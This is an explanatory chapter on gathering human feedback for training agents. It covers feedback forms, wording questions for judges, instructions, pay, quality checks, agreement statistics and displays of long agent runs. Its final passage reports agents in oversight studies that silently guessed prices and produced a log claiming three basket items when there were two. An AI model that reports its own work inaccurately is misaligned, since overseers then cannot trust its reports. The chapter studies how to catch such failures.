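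Judges may disagree about an attribute even when it has a name. In *Trace2Eval* (2026), people scored coding agents' work on several dimensions, including repair cost. Two people's scores for repair cost had a kappa of 0.16, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Yet about 97% of people's scores were within one point of the final reference grade. Both figures can be right if nearly all the scores fall in a narrow range, because scores can then be close without distinguishing good work from bad. A third person also set the reference grades after reading the first two people's scores, which probably brought the grades closer to those scores.

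Judges also commonly let one fault affect every score, as when a judge annoyed by the dropped cup marks the robot down for speed too. *PADMÉ* (2026) tries to prevent this by asking judges to compare two agent conversations on a single criterion. It warns them that a conversation can fail the task and still win on that criterion. Judges then say whether they were guessing, leaning towards their choice or certain of it, so a developer can give guesses less weight.

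### Marks on a timeline

Comparing runs works badly when no two are alike. DeepMind's researchers had this problem with agents in a simulated playroom, where a person spends five minutes giving an agent instructions and asking it questions. The rooms, tasks and conversations all differ between sessions. Their solution, described in *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), was to compare different moments of the same session.

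Judges watched a recording from the agent's viewpoint, with the conversation alongside, and moved the mouse left or right to scan through it. They clicked to add a positive mark when the agent completed an instruction or got closer to doing so, and a negative mark when it made a clear mistake or did something irrelevant. In one example from the instructions, a person had asked for an orange duck on a bedroom shelf, so picking up the duck deserved a positive mark and wandering into another room a negative one. In conversations, judges marked each of the agent's replies. They made about 14 marks per session and 5.1 million in total, and most sessions had only one judge.

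The researchers then trained a reward model that gives a score, U, to everything that has happened up to a given moment. If there are only positive marks between two moments, training applies the Bradley-Terry penalty as if the judge had preferred the later one, and if there are only negative marks, the earlier one. If there are no marks, training pulls the two scores together, and if the marks are mixed, it ignores the pair. The agent's reward for each step is the change in U.

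In the table-setting run, U should rise between 15 and 32 seconds, where all the marks are positive, and fall between 32 and 40 seconds, where the only mark is for dropping the cup. The procedure ignores the full stretch from 15 to 40 seconds because it contains both positive and negative marks, so the marks don't directly show whether dropping the cup outweighs placing the fork correctly.

The playroom agent had already learned by imitating people. The researchers continued this training but also let the agent act freely in response to people's recorded instructions, with rewards from the new model. People then tested the finished agent in live sessions and judged whether it had succeeded. It succeeded 89% of the time, which was 92% of the rate for humans in the same role (the paper also gives this figure as 93%). Because imitation had already made the agent fairly competent, its improvement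 over an agent trained by imitation alone is better evidence for the value of the marks than its overall success rate. People judged it significantly more successful than the imitation-only agent, and it succeeded about twice as often on an automatically scored test of putting one object next to another.

A second round of feedback helped further. On the tower-building task, the researchers collected marks on 55,000 sessions, retrained the agent, and repeated the process with 66,000 sessions of its new behaviour. By the end, the agent scored higher than people did.

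The researchers suspected that marks might teach short-sighted behaviour. Judges find it easiest to mark local progress, so an agent may avoid a necessary step that looks like a mistake, such as taking the plate away to lay a tablecloth. The method also treats all marks as equally important. Gains were larger for movement than for answering questions. Because the instructions were replayed, the agent couldn't get an answer if it asked for clarification.

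### Highlights, corrections and demonstrations

*RLHF-Blender* lets a judge brush over part of an image to show that it matters, and the learning algorithm receives the marked region as extra information about what to attend to. A judge of the table-setting run might brush over the cup on the floor because it stands out, even though the fault was in how the robot turned. A highlight also doesn't show whether the marked region was good or bad, so it has to supplement another form of feedback.

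To give a correction, the judge selects a moment in a recorded run and enters a better action. *RLHF-Blender* gives the example of an agent in a small grid world that makes an unnecessary turn, which the user replaces. A developer can train the agent to copy the new action, or treat the corrected run as the winner of a comparison with the original. The judge has to know which actions were possible and which action caused the problem. By 35 seconds the cup is already falling, so a useful correction has to replace an earlier action. In some playroom sessions, a second person watched the agent live, took control when it failed, completed the task and handed control back. The recordings therefore included both the mistake and a way to recover from it.

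In a demonstration, the person performs the whole task. This gives the most information, but mistakes may come from clumsy control rather than a misunderstanding of the task. In the user study in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, the interface ran at six steps per second, and the agent kept sliding in its last direction if the person did nothing. The same people had no time limit for comparisons. The control device also matters. *How Should We Teach Robots?* (2026) compares guiding a robot by hand, with a joystick and with gestures, and asks participants separately which method felt easiest and which felt most precise.

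### Live approval and disapproval

A person can approve or disapprove while the agent is acting and learning, instead of reviewing a recording later. In TAMER, a framework for this kind of training, a function Ĥ(s, a) predicts the feedback a person would give for action *a* in situation *s*. The agent takes the action with the highest predicted feedback. It doesn't add up future rewards, because TAMER assumes that the person has already considered the consequences. *Using Informative Behavior to Increase Engagement in the TAMER Framework*, by Li, Hung and colleagues, describes a Tetris version with one key for reward and another for punishment. The screen flashes blue or red to confirm each press, and pressing a key repeatedly strengthens the signal.

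The typical error is that feedback arrives late. If a robot drops a cup and the judge takes a second to react, the robot may already be reaching down for it. An algorithm that attributes the feedback to the latest action would teach the robot not to pick things up. TAMER can reduce this problem by weighting recent actions according to how likely each is to have prompted the feedback. In *GUIDE* (2024), the judge hovers the mouse over a window to give a continuous score at every step, and the algorithm assumes a constant delay. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) reports that such scores are often noisy and vary between people. It converts scores given close together in time into comparisons and combines reward models trained on several people's feedback.

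Live judges may also lose interest. Li, Whiteson and colleagues (2015), in *Using informative behavior to increase engagement while learning from human reward*, tested whether extra information would keep judges involved. Their analysis covered 51 people who trained Tetris agents online, as often as they liked over seven days. One group saw the ordinary game, another also saw a bar graph of the agent's uncertainty, and the third saw a graph of how many lines the agent had cleared in each game.

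| | Ordinary game | Agent's uncertainty | Past performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of feedback, relative to ordinary game | 1 | 3.9 | 1.7 |
| Training time, relative to ordinary game | 1 | 1.3 | 2.2 |
| Lines cleared per game by the final agent | 926.5 | 645.1 | 1,241.8 |

The people who saw the agent's uncertainty gave by far the most feedback, but their agents had the lowest average score. The graph showed uncertainty as the difference between the current board and the most similar boards on which the person had already given feedback. Any feedback therefore reduced the displayed uncertainty, even if the feedback was wrong. Li and colleagues suspect that people focused on reducing the displayed uncertainty instead of teaching the agent to play well, and a simulation of a trainer who did this supported their explanation.

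The increases in feedback were statistically significant, but the differences in score were not. The study is therefore good evidence that a display can change how much feedback people give, but only suggestive evidence that it changes what the agent learns. The performance display also relied on an automatic count of cleared lines, so it can't be used for many tasks. The same limitation applies to the true rewards that Cao and colleagues displayed.

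### Answering in words

For some judges, the effort of answering matters more than how much information each answer gives. Shankar, Ding and Gao asked ten adults with paralysis to watch videos of a kitchen robot and express their preferences in three ways. A questionnaire took an average of 4 minutes 10 seconds, and free comments in speech or text took 6 minutes 16 seconds. The third method, comparing every pair of settings, required 153 comparisons, and participants completed only about 41 within the 30-minute limit.

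Participants found comments much less demanding than comparisons. They also found comments less mentally and physically demanding than the questionnaire, although comments took longer. The test put comparisons at a disadvantage, because a system that chose informative pairs would have needed fewer of them. The researchers also had to use language models to turn the comments into rules for the robot, and a misunderstanding at that step could produce rules the person didn't intend.

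*PrioriTouch* (2025) reports a similar preference among 11 people without mobility limitations who gave feedback on a robot's touch. Ten preferred describing the touch to setting magnitudes. They found describing less demanding, though it was less precise.

### What makes an answer useful

Metz and colleagues surveyed 141 papers and grouped the qualities of good feedback under seven headings:

| Quality | What a builder can ask |
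|---|---|
| Expressiveness | Can judges say what they mean? |
| Ease | How much time and effort does an answer take? |
| Definiteness | Does the record show how certain the judge was? |
| Context independence | How much does the answer depend on the circumstances? |
| Precision | Do repeated answers agree? |
| Unbiasedness | Do the errors lean in one direction? |
| Informativeness | Does the answer teach the reward model anything new? |

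They use these to derive four requirements for an interface. It should let people give feedback that matches their intentions, keep the effort low, measure uncertainty, and record context, including whether the system asked for the answer. People who volunteer feedback may do so only when behaviour is very good or very bad, so a developer shouldn't treat their answers as a fair sample.

The framework also sorts feedback along nine dimensions, such as whether the person evaluates, instructs or describes, and whether the answer concerns one step or a whole run. It is more useful as a checklist than as a way to predict which form of feedback will work best. Metz and colleagues expect comparisons of observed behaviour to be among the most consistent forms, which fits the results for paintings. But the qualities can conflict. With groups of clips, Kompatscher and colleagues' users gave more preferences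 per session, but the task was harder. Comments were easy for Shankar and colleagues' participants but needed interpretation.

### Matching the form to the task

Pairwise comparison is a good default for short clips that start from similar situations, especially when quality is easy to recognise but hard to define, as with a smooth walk or a backflip. Ratings suit runs that have no comparable run, and decisions that depend on a fixed standard. If the builder needs to know why an agent is failing, having judges score named attributes works better, provided they can tell the attributes apart.

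Timeline marks best suit long, varied runs with recognisable steps, though the builder should also ask for a verdict on the whole run to catch steps that only look like progress. Live approval is practical when actions are slow enough to judge one by one and mistakes do no lasting harm. It is a poor choice for an agent that sends e-mails, because the judge can only disapprove after the message has gone.

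Demonstrations are most useful when the agent can't yet do the task, since it learns little from a comparison of two very bad attempts. Corrections become more useful once the agent fails only at particular points. Non-experts may be unable to provide either, since both require performing the task or at least the difficult step. Comments are worth the extra processing when judges have few chances to answer or find the controls tiring.

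A builder can also change the form of feedback during a project. For the table-setting robot, it would make sense to start with a few demonstrations, use timeline marks while the robot drops things, and switch to comparisons when most runs succeed and differ mainly in how gracefully it moves. A small set of ratings at the end could show whether people would accept the robot in their kitchens.

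## Wording the question, instructing judges and checking their labels

Once the builder has chosen a form of answer, someone has to write the question that goes above the clips. If the question is "Which is better?", two careful judges can understand it differently and give opposite answers about the same pair.

### Two meanings of "better"

In a simple delivery game, a van loses 1 point for every move, gains 1 for each coin it picks up and gains 50 for reaching a goal, which ends the game. It can pick up each coin only once, and the goal is 10 moves away. In clip A, the van makes three moves away from the goal and picks up two coins. In clip B, it makes three moves towards the goal and picks up nothing.

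The total reward collected in a clip is its partial return. A judge who counts only what happened in the clip will choose A, because A's partial return is −3 + 2 = −1 and B's is −3.

A judge who asks which van made better decisions will choose B. Regret measures how much a clip loses against the best possible play:

regret = best total from the start − (partial return + best total from where the clip ends)

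The best total from the start is 50 − 10 = 40, because fetching the coins would take six extra moves to gain two points. In clip A the van scores −1 and ends 13 moves from the goal, where the best remaining total is 37, so the clip's regret is 40 − (−1 + 37) = 4. In clip B the van scores −3 and ends 7 moves from the goal, where the best remaining total is 43, so the regret is 40 − (−3 + 43) = 0.

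The Bradley-Terry formula can turn either quantity into a prediction of whether a judge will prefer A or B. A leads by 2 points on partial return, which gives a probability of 0.88 that the judge prefers A, but B leads by 4 points on regret, which gives a probability of 0.98 that the judge prefers B.

A reward model that scores each step and adds up the scores assumes that judges compare partial returns. Suppose they compare regrets instead and choose B. If the model can learn only one value for a move and one for a coin, the three moves on each side cancel out, and the only explanation left is that coins are bad. The agent then learns to avoid coins. A more flexible model may do less damage. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which a model trained on this mismatch learned how good each action was,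 which an agent can still use.

In a game without chance, the two meanings agree if both clips start from the same position and run until the game ends, because nothing is left to gain. The ambiguity therefore mostly affects clips that stop partway.

When outcomes depend on chance, there is a third meaning, the change in expected return. Someone who buys a lottery ticket and wins has made a bad decision with a good result. Regret measures only the decision, while the change in expected return also includes the result. It is the reward collected during the clip, plus the best expected total reward from the end of the clip onward, minus the best expected total reward from the start. Without chance, it equals regret with the sign reversed.

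### Steering judges towards one meaning

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried three ways of getting judges to use the meaning that the reward model assumes. They used a delivery game like the one above, with rough roads, roadblocks and sheep to avoid. They taught the judges its rules and points first, so the researchers could calculate the partial return and regret of every clip and see which of the two measures each answer matched. The reward model learned only from the answers.

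In the first experiment, after exclusions, 39 judges saw the value of each clip's partial return, 43 saw the value of its regret and 42 saw neither. Each judge compared 35 to 50 pairs of clips and answered "Which shows better behavior?", with no instruction to use the values.

In the second experiment, the researchers trained judges to follow one meaning, with ten people in each group. The judges learned to calculate the quantity, studied a worked example, practised on pairs with feedback and read warnings about the wrong way to decide. They then judged 50 new pairs without help. The trained groups also saw a different question, such as "which path has the highest score so far?", so the experiment tested training and wording together.

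In the third experiment, three groups of nine people differed only in the question they answered. One group answered "Which path do you prefer?", the partial return group answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", and the regret group answered "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

| What changed | Intended meaning | Match without the change | Match with the change | Learned rewards |
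|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity displayed | Partial return | 48.6% | 75.3% | Better |
| Quantity displayed | Regret | 55.9% | 75.8% | Better |
| Training | Partial return | 53.7% | 75.5% | Worse |
| Training | Regret | 68.8% | 75.4% | Better |
| Question only | Partial return | 54.8% | 65.2% | Better |
| Question only | Regret | 69.9% | 68.7% | Better |

The match is the share of answers that fit the intended meaning. To test the learned rewards, the researchers divided the answers into training sets of various sizes and trained a reward model on each. They counted how often the resulting agents scored above 0.9, on a scale where random play scores 0 and the best possible play scores 1.

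The display had a large effect, even though judges were free to ignore it. Cao and colleagues didn't make this comparison when they showed their volunteers the true reward, so the result strengthens the suspicion that such a number steers people. The display is presented only as a proof of concept, since a builder who could calculate the number wouldn't need the judges.

Training for partial return improved the labels but made the learned rewards worse. The researchers traced this to the choice of pairs. If both clips have three steps, adding 10 points to every step adds 30 to each total and leaves the difference unchanged. The answers then can't show whether moving loses points or earns them, and if the learned reward wrongly gives points for moving, the agent may never finish a delivery. Pairs in which one clip reaches the goal early can show which is true, but the experiment had few of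 them. When the researchers added 50 such pairs with calculated answers, the rewards learned under the partial return model improved for every group.

Changing the question takes by far the least effort of the methods, but its effect was modest. It significantly shifted answers towards partial return but had no measurable effect in shifting them towards regret. In a version of the game with tunnels that sent the van to a random place, ten people per group answered each question. "Which path do you prefer to start with?" was meant to elicit the change in expected return, but it significantly shifted answers towards regret. The researchers had chosen their wordings for the main experiment by voting among themselves. A builder would do better to try several wordings on a few judges and ask them to explain their choices.

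The researchers also tested whether training carries over to a new game, which matters because a builder can't teach judges the true reward of a real task. Judges trained on the delivery game then compared clips from a spaceship game with different rules and points. Training for partial return raised the match from 60.0% to 86.3%. Training for regret left it almost unchanged, at 72.6% compared with 72.9% without training.

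Fatigue is a plausible reason. On a scale from 1 to 7, the regret group rated the difficulty of staying focused at 2.4, compared with 1.2 for the partial return group. They also rated their own ability to work out the quantity lower, at 4.6 compared with 6.0. But the untrained judges already matched regret fairly well, which left less room for improvement. The rewards learned from the regret group's answers were still better than those learned from the untrained group's, and how closely the answers matched regret doesn't explain why.

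In all the deterministic games, the answers of judges who received no steering matched regret more often than partial return. A builder who can't train judges might therefore do better to build the reward model on regret than to try to change how judges answer. However, the evidence comes from small grid games and mostly from groups of nine or ten people. The significance tests also treat each answer as independent, although each person gave about 50. In the training experiment, the researchers excluded 9 of 19 people from each of two groups but only 1 of 11 from the regret group.

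### Whether steering changes what people want

One objection to training people to give certain answers is that the builder is no longer measuring their preferences. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply that they change only how people express a preference, not the underlying reward. In their experiments this is largely true by design, because the researchers had told everyone what a coin and a delivery were worth, so the judges had no preferences of their own about the van that training could distort.

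Outside such a game, the line is harder to draw. Suppose judges compare two robots clearing a table, and one robot works faster but bangs the plates. Asking "Which has better immediate outcomes?" may lead judges to ignore the noise, although they would mind it in their own kitchen. Even in the delivery game, judges trained on partial return often thought the rule they were following was wrong. They rated their agreement with it at 4.2 out of 7, compared with 6.3 for those trained on regret.

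The builder also can't entirely avoid influencing judges. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) draws on decades of survey research showing that people often construct an opinion when asked for one, using whatever the question brings to mind. Even a plain question affects their answers, in ways the builder doesn't know.

How much steering is acceptable depends on why the designer is asking. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes three roles for judges. They may extend the designer's own view to cases the designer has no time to judge, provide evidence about a fact or about what a community thinks, or have authority to decide how the system should behave because they represent the people it affects. Training judges to apply a definition suits the first role. It can also help judges providing evidence about a fact, if the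 definition is right. It defeats the purpose of giving judges authority, because the designer has already made the decision the judges were supposed to make.

Coyne also shows how a question's wording can fit the judge's role. A judge who is asked "Which best fits company policy?" stands in for the designer, while one who is asked "Do you think that most people would find this offensive?" gives evidence about other people. A judge who is asked what the system should be allowed to do acts as a decision-maker. A builder who asks about company policy shouldn't report the answers as what the public wants.

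It would be sensible to give a small group of judges a plain question and compare their answers with those of the steered group. If the two groups differ mainly over whether unfinished progress counts, the steering is probably working as intended. If they differ over noise, safety or manners, the steered question has excluded something that people care about.

### Writing the instructions

Yuan and colleagues ran one of the few tests of how instructions affect judgements of agents. They hired about 100 workers aged 18 to 45, none with experience of robotics or reinforcement learning. Experts labelled 300 clips of a driving task with a left turn, and five workers labelled 100 clips under each of three conditions. In the first, workers saw only a description of the task. In the second, they also saw five examples labelled and explained by experts. In the third, the researchers also discarded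 labels from workers who fell below an accuracy threshold on a small set of expert-labelled items, and improved the task description when they noticed common mistakes.

Accuracy rose at each stage and reached 98% agreement with the experts in the last. This is good evidence that the stages work in combination, but the last was bound to score well because the researchers removed labels that disagreed with the experts before measuring agreement. If the experts had misunderstood what makes a good left turn, the workers would have learned the same mistake. The study also used five workers on one task, so it can't establish how much each stage would help elsewhere.

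The labels from the wider project were useful for training. In the left-turn task, agents trained on the workers' answers succeeded 70% of the time, compared with 53% for agents trained on a hand-designed reward with eight factors and 52% for agents trained on answers that a program derived from that reward. On the other two driving tasks, the hand-designed reward did better than the workers' answers.

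The published instructions put the criteria in an order worth copying. For a walking robot, judges first check whether one robot is about to fall or is walking abnormally. If so, the other one wins, even if it has covered less ground. If both walk normally, the one that goes further wins. If these rules don't decide the comparison, judges may answer "equal". For Atari games, judges were also asked to play for at least ten minutes before judging.

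They also have two faults that a pilot might catch. The stated goal includes saving energy, but no rule mentions energy, and judges can't see it. And if both robots stumble, the better one is whichever keeps a normal posture longer or travels further, so judges have no way to choose when one robot keeps its posture longer and the other travels further.

The instructions define "better" differently across tasks. In most of the games, the better clip is the one with the higher score, which amounts to judging by partial return. In a maze task, a robot making progress is better than one walking in the wrong direction, which is closer to judging by regret. Each rule makes sense for its task, but a builder who trains all the reward models in the same way should know that the rules differ.

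For the table-setting robot from the previous section, the instructions might read:

1. Prefer the run that leaves the table safer and cleaner to eat at. Anything that touched the floor counts as dirty, even if the robot put it back.
2. If the runs are equal on that, prefer the more complete table.
3. If they are still equal, prefer the run with smoother movement.
4. Choose "equal" if none of this separates them, and "can't tell" if something blocks your view.

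The first rule tells judges in advance how to treat the dropped cup. Without it, one judge would consider only the finished table, while another would also take into account that the cup fell on the floor. The worked examples should include a case like this, where two rules conflict, because judges rarely need help with easy pairs.

A narrower question needs fewer rules. Balsells, Torne and colleagues (2023), in *Autonomous Robotic Reinforcement Learning with Asynchronous Human Feedback*, asked crowd workers only which of two situations was closer to the goal. A wheeled robot learned to cross a living room with 453 answers from 40 people over eight hours, and an arm learned to push a bowl with 200 answers from 22 people in an hour. Both robots started with about ten demonstrations. The answers only guided where the robots explored, and the system was designed to tolerate mistakes in them.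 The question worked because only distance to the goal mattered, and a builder could not use the answers to check whether the robot had scratched the furniture.

### Pilots and pay

A pilot should come before the main collection. A handful of judges label perhaps 20 pairs each, then explain their choices. The builder looks for rules that nobody applied, pairs that split the judges and buttons that people misunderstood, then rewrites the instructions. The builder repeats the pilot with new judges, because the first group already knows what the instructions were meant to say.

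The pilot can also be used to set pay. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues set their fees so that someone working at the median speed in a pilot would earn $15 an hour. They paid $7.50 in the training experiment and $3.75 when only the question changed, because judges who didn't learn a meaning took about half as long. For 50 answers, that is 15 cents each with training and 7.5 cents without. Guesses about how long a task takes can be far off. The BASALT organisers expected theirs to take 15 minutes, and it took five.

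Excluding judges raises the cost of each usable one. In the experiment that changed only the question, the researchers excluded 33 of 60 people for misunderstanding the game or not paying attention. If all 60 received the fee, each usable judge cost about $8.30 instead of $3.75. Losing more than half the judges also suggests that the explanation of the game should have been clearer.

Higher pay helps most when it rewards accuracy and the judges know what accuracy means. *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators* (2023) reports an experiment with 307 people labelling images. The group with clear rules and a bonus for accurate work was the most accurate, at 86.7%. Judging an agent is harder than labelling images, and a builder usually can't score most of the answers, so the bonus has to depend on a small number of items with known answers.

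### Hidden checks

These items, often called golden questions, look like all the others, so judges can't save their effort for them. They are a sensible precaution, since according to *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025), noise in preference labels often exceeds 20%. (Planting faults in an agent's work to see whether judges notice is a related method, covered later.)

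One or two golden questions aren't enough to exclude anyone fairly. Someone who guesses between two options will get a single question right half the time. With 10 questions and a pass mark of 7, a guesser passes 17% of the time, while a judge who is right 80% of the time fails 12% of the time. With 20 questions and a pass mark of 14, those figures fall to 6% and 9%. Twenty golden questions would take up too much of a 50-pair session, so spreading them over several sessions is better.

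Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues instead checked for a mistake that no attentive judge should make. They dropped anyone who ever preferred a clip in which the van hit a sheep, the worst possible result, to one in which it didn't. They also gave a short test on the rules and set the pass mark based on the spread of scores. Builders should fix the pass mark before seeing how it affects the results, so that they aren't tempted to keep the judges who give the expected answers.

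Repeating items tests a judge's consistency without needing a correct answer. The builder shows a judge the same pair again later, with left and right swapped, and counts how often the choice stays the same. Swapping the sides matters because a judge who always clicks "left" would otherwise look consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend also repeating some items in different words, to see whether the judge is responding to the behaviour or to the phrasing. The gap should be long enough for people to forget their first answer. In *Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation* (2025), a small study with five people per group, judges relabelled a tenth of the examples after a week.

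Excluding inconsistent judges can change the conclusions as well as clean the data. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the least consistent judges' ratings of harmfulness, the majority verdict changed for 18.6% of the prompts, and the average rating moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. Removing people who answered at random in both directions would have had much less effect. Builders should therefore report results with and without the excluded judges.

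### Fatigue and other patterns of error

People's judgements change as they work through more pairs. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Arzate Cruz and Igarashi, 2020) found that people who train agents tend to give less feedback over time, and that less of it is positive. A reward model trained on this feedback could wrongly show the agent getting worse. However, some of the studies reviewed found more positive feedback when people noticed the agent improving.

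Tired judges may also repeat the same label more often. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) followed three people labelling the sentiment of texts. At first, each gave the same label about 1.4 to 1.5 times in a row on average. By the sixth and seventh batches, this had risen to between 1.7 and 1.9. From the fifth batch on, two of the three also gave more streaks of five or more identical labels. Agreement fell most steeply in those same batches.

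The same measure is easy to use for comparisons. If a program places the clips left and right at random and there are no ties, a careful judge's answers should look like coin tosses, with an average streak of 2 answers for the same side. An average of 4 suggests that the judge has stopped looking at the clips. Without random placement, a long streak might only mean that the better clip kept appearing on the same side.

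A judge's standards can drift even when the judge isn't tired, as happened with the FARPLS participant who changed his mind about knocked-over cans. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends calibration tasks and periodic audits to counter drift. Comparing early and late answers to the same items can help distinguish drift from fatigue. A tired judge makes more mistakes on golden questions, while a judge whose standards have changed still gets the clear ones right but shifts consistently in one direction on the rest.

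Reward models usually allow for none of this and treat errors as random, more likely on close pairs and equally likely in either direction. Lindner and El-Assady (2022), in *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*, argue that this is too simple because people differ from each other, respond to their circumstances and change over time. They describe a benchmark, B-Pref, that simulates judges who make mistakes, skip some pairs or give too much weight to whatever they saw last. They consider it a step in the right direction, but note that its simulated errors aren't based on data from people.

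The last of these errors shows why the difference matters. Suppose two three-second clips each contain one fault worth −1, in the first second of clip A and the last second of clip B. The totals are equal, so the Bradley-Terry model predicts an even split. A judge who gives the last second full weight, the one before it half and the first a quarter values A at −0.25 and B at −1, and prefers A 68% of the time. Collecting more answers from judges like this only reinforces the reward model's error of scoring late faults as worse than early ones. The builder could catch the bias by including a few pairs of clips with the same fault at different times.

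### Measuring agreement between judges

When two people judge the same runs, the simplest measure is how often they agree. That can be misleading, because people who nearly always give the same answer will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Suppose two judges agree on 80 runs out of 100, and each calls half of the runs good. By chance, they would both say "good" on 25% of runs and both say "bad" on another 25%, so the expected agreement is 0.5. Kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6.

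Now suppose they still agree on 80 runs, but each calls 90 of them good. The expected agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and kappa is (0.8 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = −0.11. The counts show what has happened:

| | Second judge: good | Second judge: bad |
|---|---|---|
| First judge: good | 80 | 10 |
| First judge: bad | 10 | 0 |

The judges agreed 80% of the time, but each marked ten runs as bad and they never marked the same one. Their labels don't help a builder who wants to find failures.

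When nearly all the runs really are good, a few mistakes can make kappa low even if the judges were careful. The builder should also look at the table of counts, and include enough failures in the test to measure agreement on them. For pairwise comparisons without ties and with the sides placed at random, chance agreement is about 0.5, so kappa is roughly twice the observed agreement, minus 1.

A high kappa doesn't mean that the judges are right. Two people who both mistakenly think a robot hand in front of a ball is holding it will agree perfectly. In Coyne's view, agreement is a sensible test only when there is one answer to find. If the judges are there to represent a varied public, their disagreement may be the information the builder needs.

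### Majority votes

A common way to reduce mistakes is to show each pair to three judges and use the majority answer. If each judge is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, all three are right with probability 0.8³ = 0.512, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.384. The majority is therefore right 90% of the time. With five judges, it would be right 94% of the time.

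Taking a majority vote improves accuracy only if the judges make different mistakes. Suppose each judge is right on 80% of runs, but a misleading display causes all of them to mislabel the same tenth of the runs, and their other mistakes are independent. The majority of three judges is then right on only 87% of runs, and adding more judges can't raise that above 90%. If the judges share all their mistakes, three are no more accurate than one and cost three times as much.

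Majority voting can make labels less accurate. On a type of run where each judge is right only 40% of the time, a majority of three is right 35% of the time. This could happen when non-experts compare two statistical analyses and the worse one has the better charts.

Shared errors can come from the display, the instructions or the working conditions. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises the possibility that working conditions shift people's answers in the same direction, so that the errors carry over into the reward model. If all three judges see a difficult pair at the end of a long session, they may all use the same shortcut. Giving each judge the pairs in a different order makes this less likely and takes no extra effort.

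For training, it may be better to use the extra judges on new pairs, since the reward model can average out random errors across many similar clips. Three votes per pair make more sense in an evaluation, or for the golden questions, where a single wrong label can exclude good judges.

### Telling error from disagreement

A two-to-one vote can mean that one judge made a mistake or that one judge wants something different. Showing the judges the same item again helps to tell which. If 20 people compare a fast, noisy robot with a slow, quiet one and split 10 to 10, they could all be guessing, or they could be two groups with settled tastes. When they see the same pair a week later, only about 10 will repeat their answer if they were guessing, but nearly all 20 will if their tastes are settled.

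In the first case, the pair is too close, the display hides something or the judges have no view. Ghafouri and colleagues advise excluding such answers or giving them less weight. They suggest improving the question and cautiously interpreting weak preferences that shift with the context, since these still carry some information.

Judges who disagree consistently may have understood the question differently. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one person may take to mean informative and another emotionally supportive. Each will answer repeated items consistently, so the builder has to ask for reasons to find the problem. If half of the judges chose the fast robot because they thought the task was timed, the instructions should say that it isn't. If they knew it wasn't timed and still preferred speed, they really do disagree with the other judges.

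If 12 of 20 informed judges prefer the quiet robot, a majority vote records a plain win for it and discards the other eight judges' preference. The builder can instead store the result as (0.6, 0.4), and the usual penalty will train the reward model to predict a 60% preference. That is more accurate, but a single reward model still produces one compromise robot, which might be moderately fast and moderately noisy, and please nobody. If the groups are large enough, it may be better to train a reward model for each, or to let the owner choose a setting.

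Coyne's main recommendation is to split the judgement into parts and treat each according to the role the judges play in it. For a robot that clears restaurant tables, whether it broke a glass is a fact, so the builder can use golden questions and a majority vote. The restaurant decides whether the robot followed its rules for handling leftovers, and the manager can overrule the judges. A representative group of diners should decide how close the robot should come to them, and the builder has no reason to remove a judge from that group for being in the minority.

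## Displaying long agent runs for review

Clear instructions and careful judges don't help much when a run is too long to read. Judges can compare two short clips in a few seconds, but agents that work across web pages, files and code can run for hours. In *Atlas*, Suh, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 researchers and research engineers whose agents typically ran for 5 minutes to over 19 hours. Nine of them needed at least an hour to make sense of a run, and the two with the longest runs needed more than two hours.

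Cutting a long computer task into clips doesn't work well, because a single ordinary-looking step can decide the outcome. A robot's limp, by contrast, is visible in most clips. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) analysed coding sessions with a median of 59 actions. If one action in a session of that length is the mistake, a random excerpt of five consecutive actions has at most a 9% chance of including it. Even a judge who gets the right excerpt may not recognise the mistake, because it may depend on a page the agent read half an hour earlier. Matching excerpts from two runs for comparison is also hard, because two agents with the same task may visit different sites in a different order.

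The judge therefore needs some shortened account of the whole run, and whatever shortens the run can also remove the mistake.

### A guess about an aquarium ticket

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, February 2026) reports three studies of this problem, each with 12 people. All the participants worked for one large technology firm and had some experience with agents. They used Magentic-UI, a system with an agent that browses the web, runs code and handles files. Its display shows the plan, a written description of every action, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots.

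In the first study, participants ran several tasks at once and could step in whenever they liked. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of day tickets for four visits. The family had two adults and children aged 5 and 2. Of the 12 attempts that finished, 10 gave a wrong answer. The most common error, in six attempts, was that the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated one. Only three of those six participants noticed, and none of the three went on to find the correct answer.

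The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, although the aquarium has separate prices for residents. Two participants noticed, one because Magentic-UI asked about it and the other because they happened to be watching at the time. Ticket prices also varied by day, and the three participants who noticed this wanted to handle it in different ways, such as using the average price, the highest price or only weekend prices.

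Some made-up prices show how much such details can matter. Suppose a day ticket costs $40 for an adult and $30 for the older child, the younger child gets in free, and passes for the whole family cost $350. Four visits cost $440 in day tickets, so the passes save $90. If the agent guesses $20 for the older child, the saving falls to $50. If the family are residents and get 20% off day tickets, the saving is only $2. In each case the agent visits the right website, does the arithmetic correctly and gives a plausible answer.

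Participants missed errors in the other tasks too. Five of ten attempts to list a website's tuna appetisers were wrong, usually because the agent hadn't scrolled down to a section whose heading was already on the screen. One person ordering a pizza with extras believed a log entry saying that the agent had added three items to the basket, but the basket contained two.

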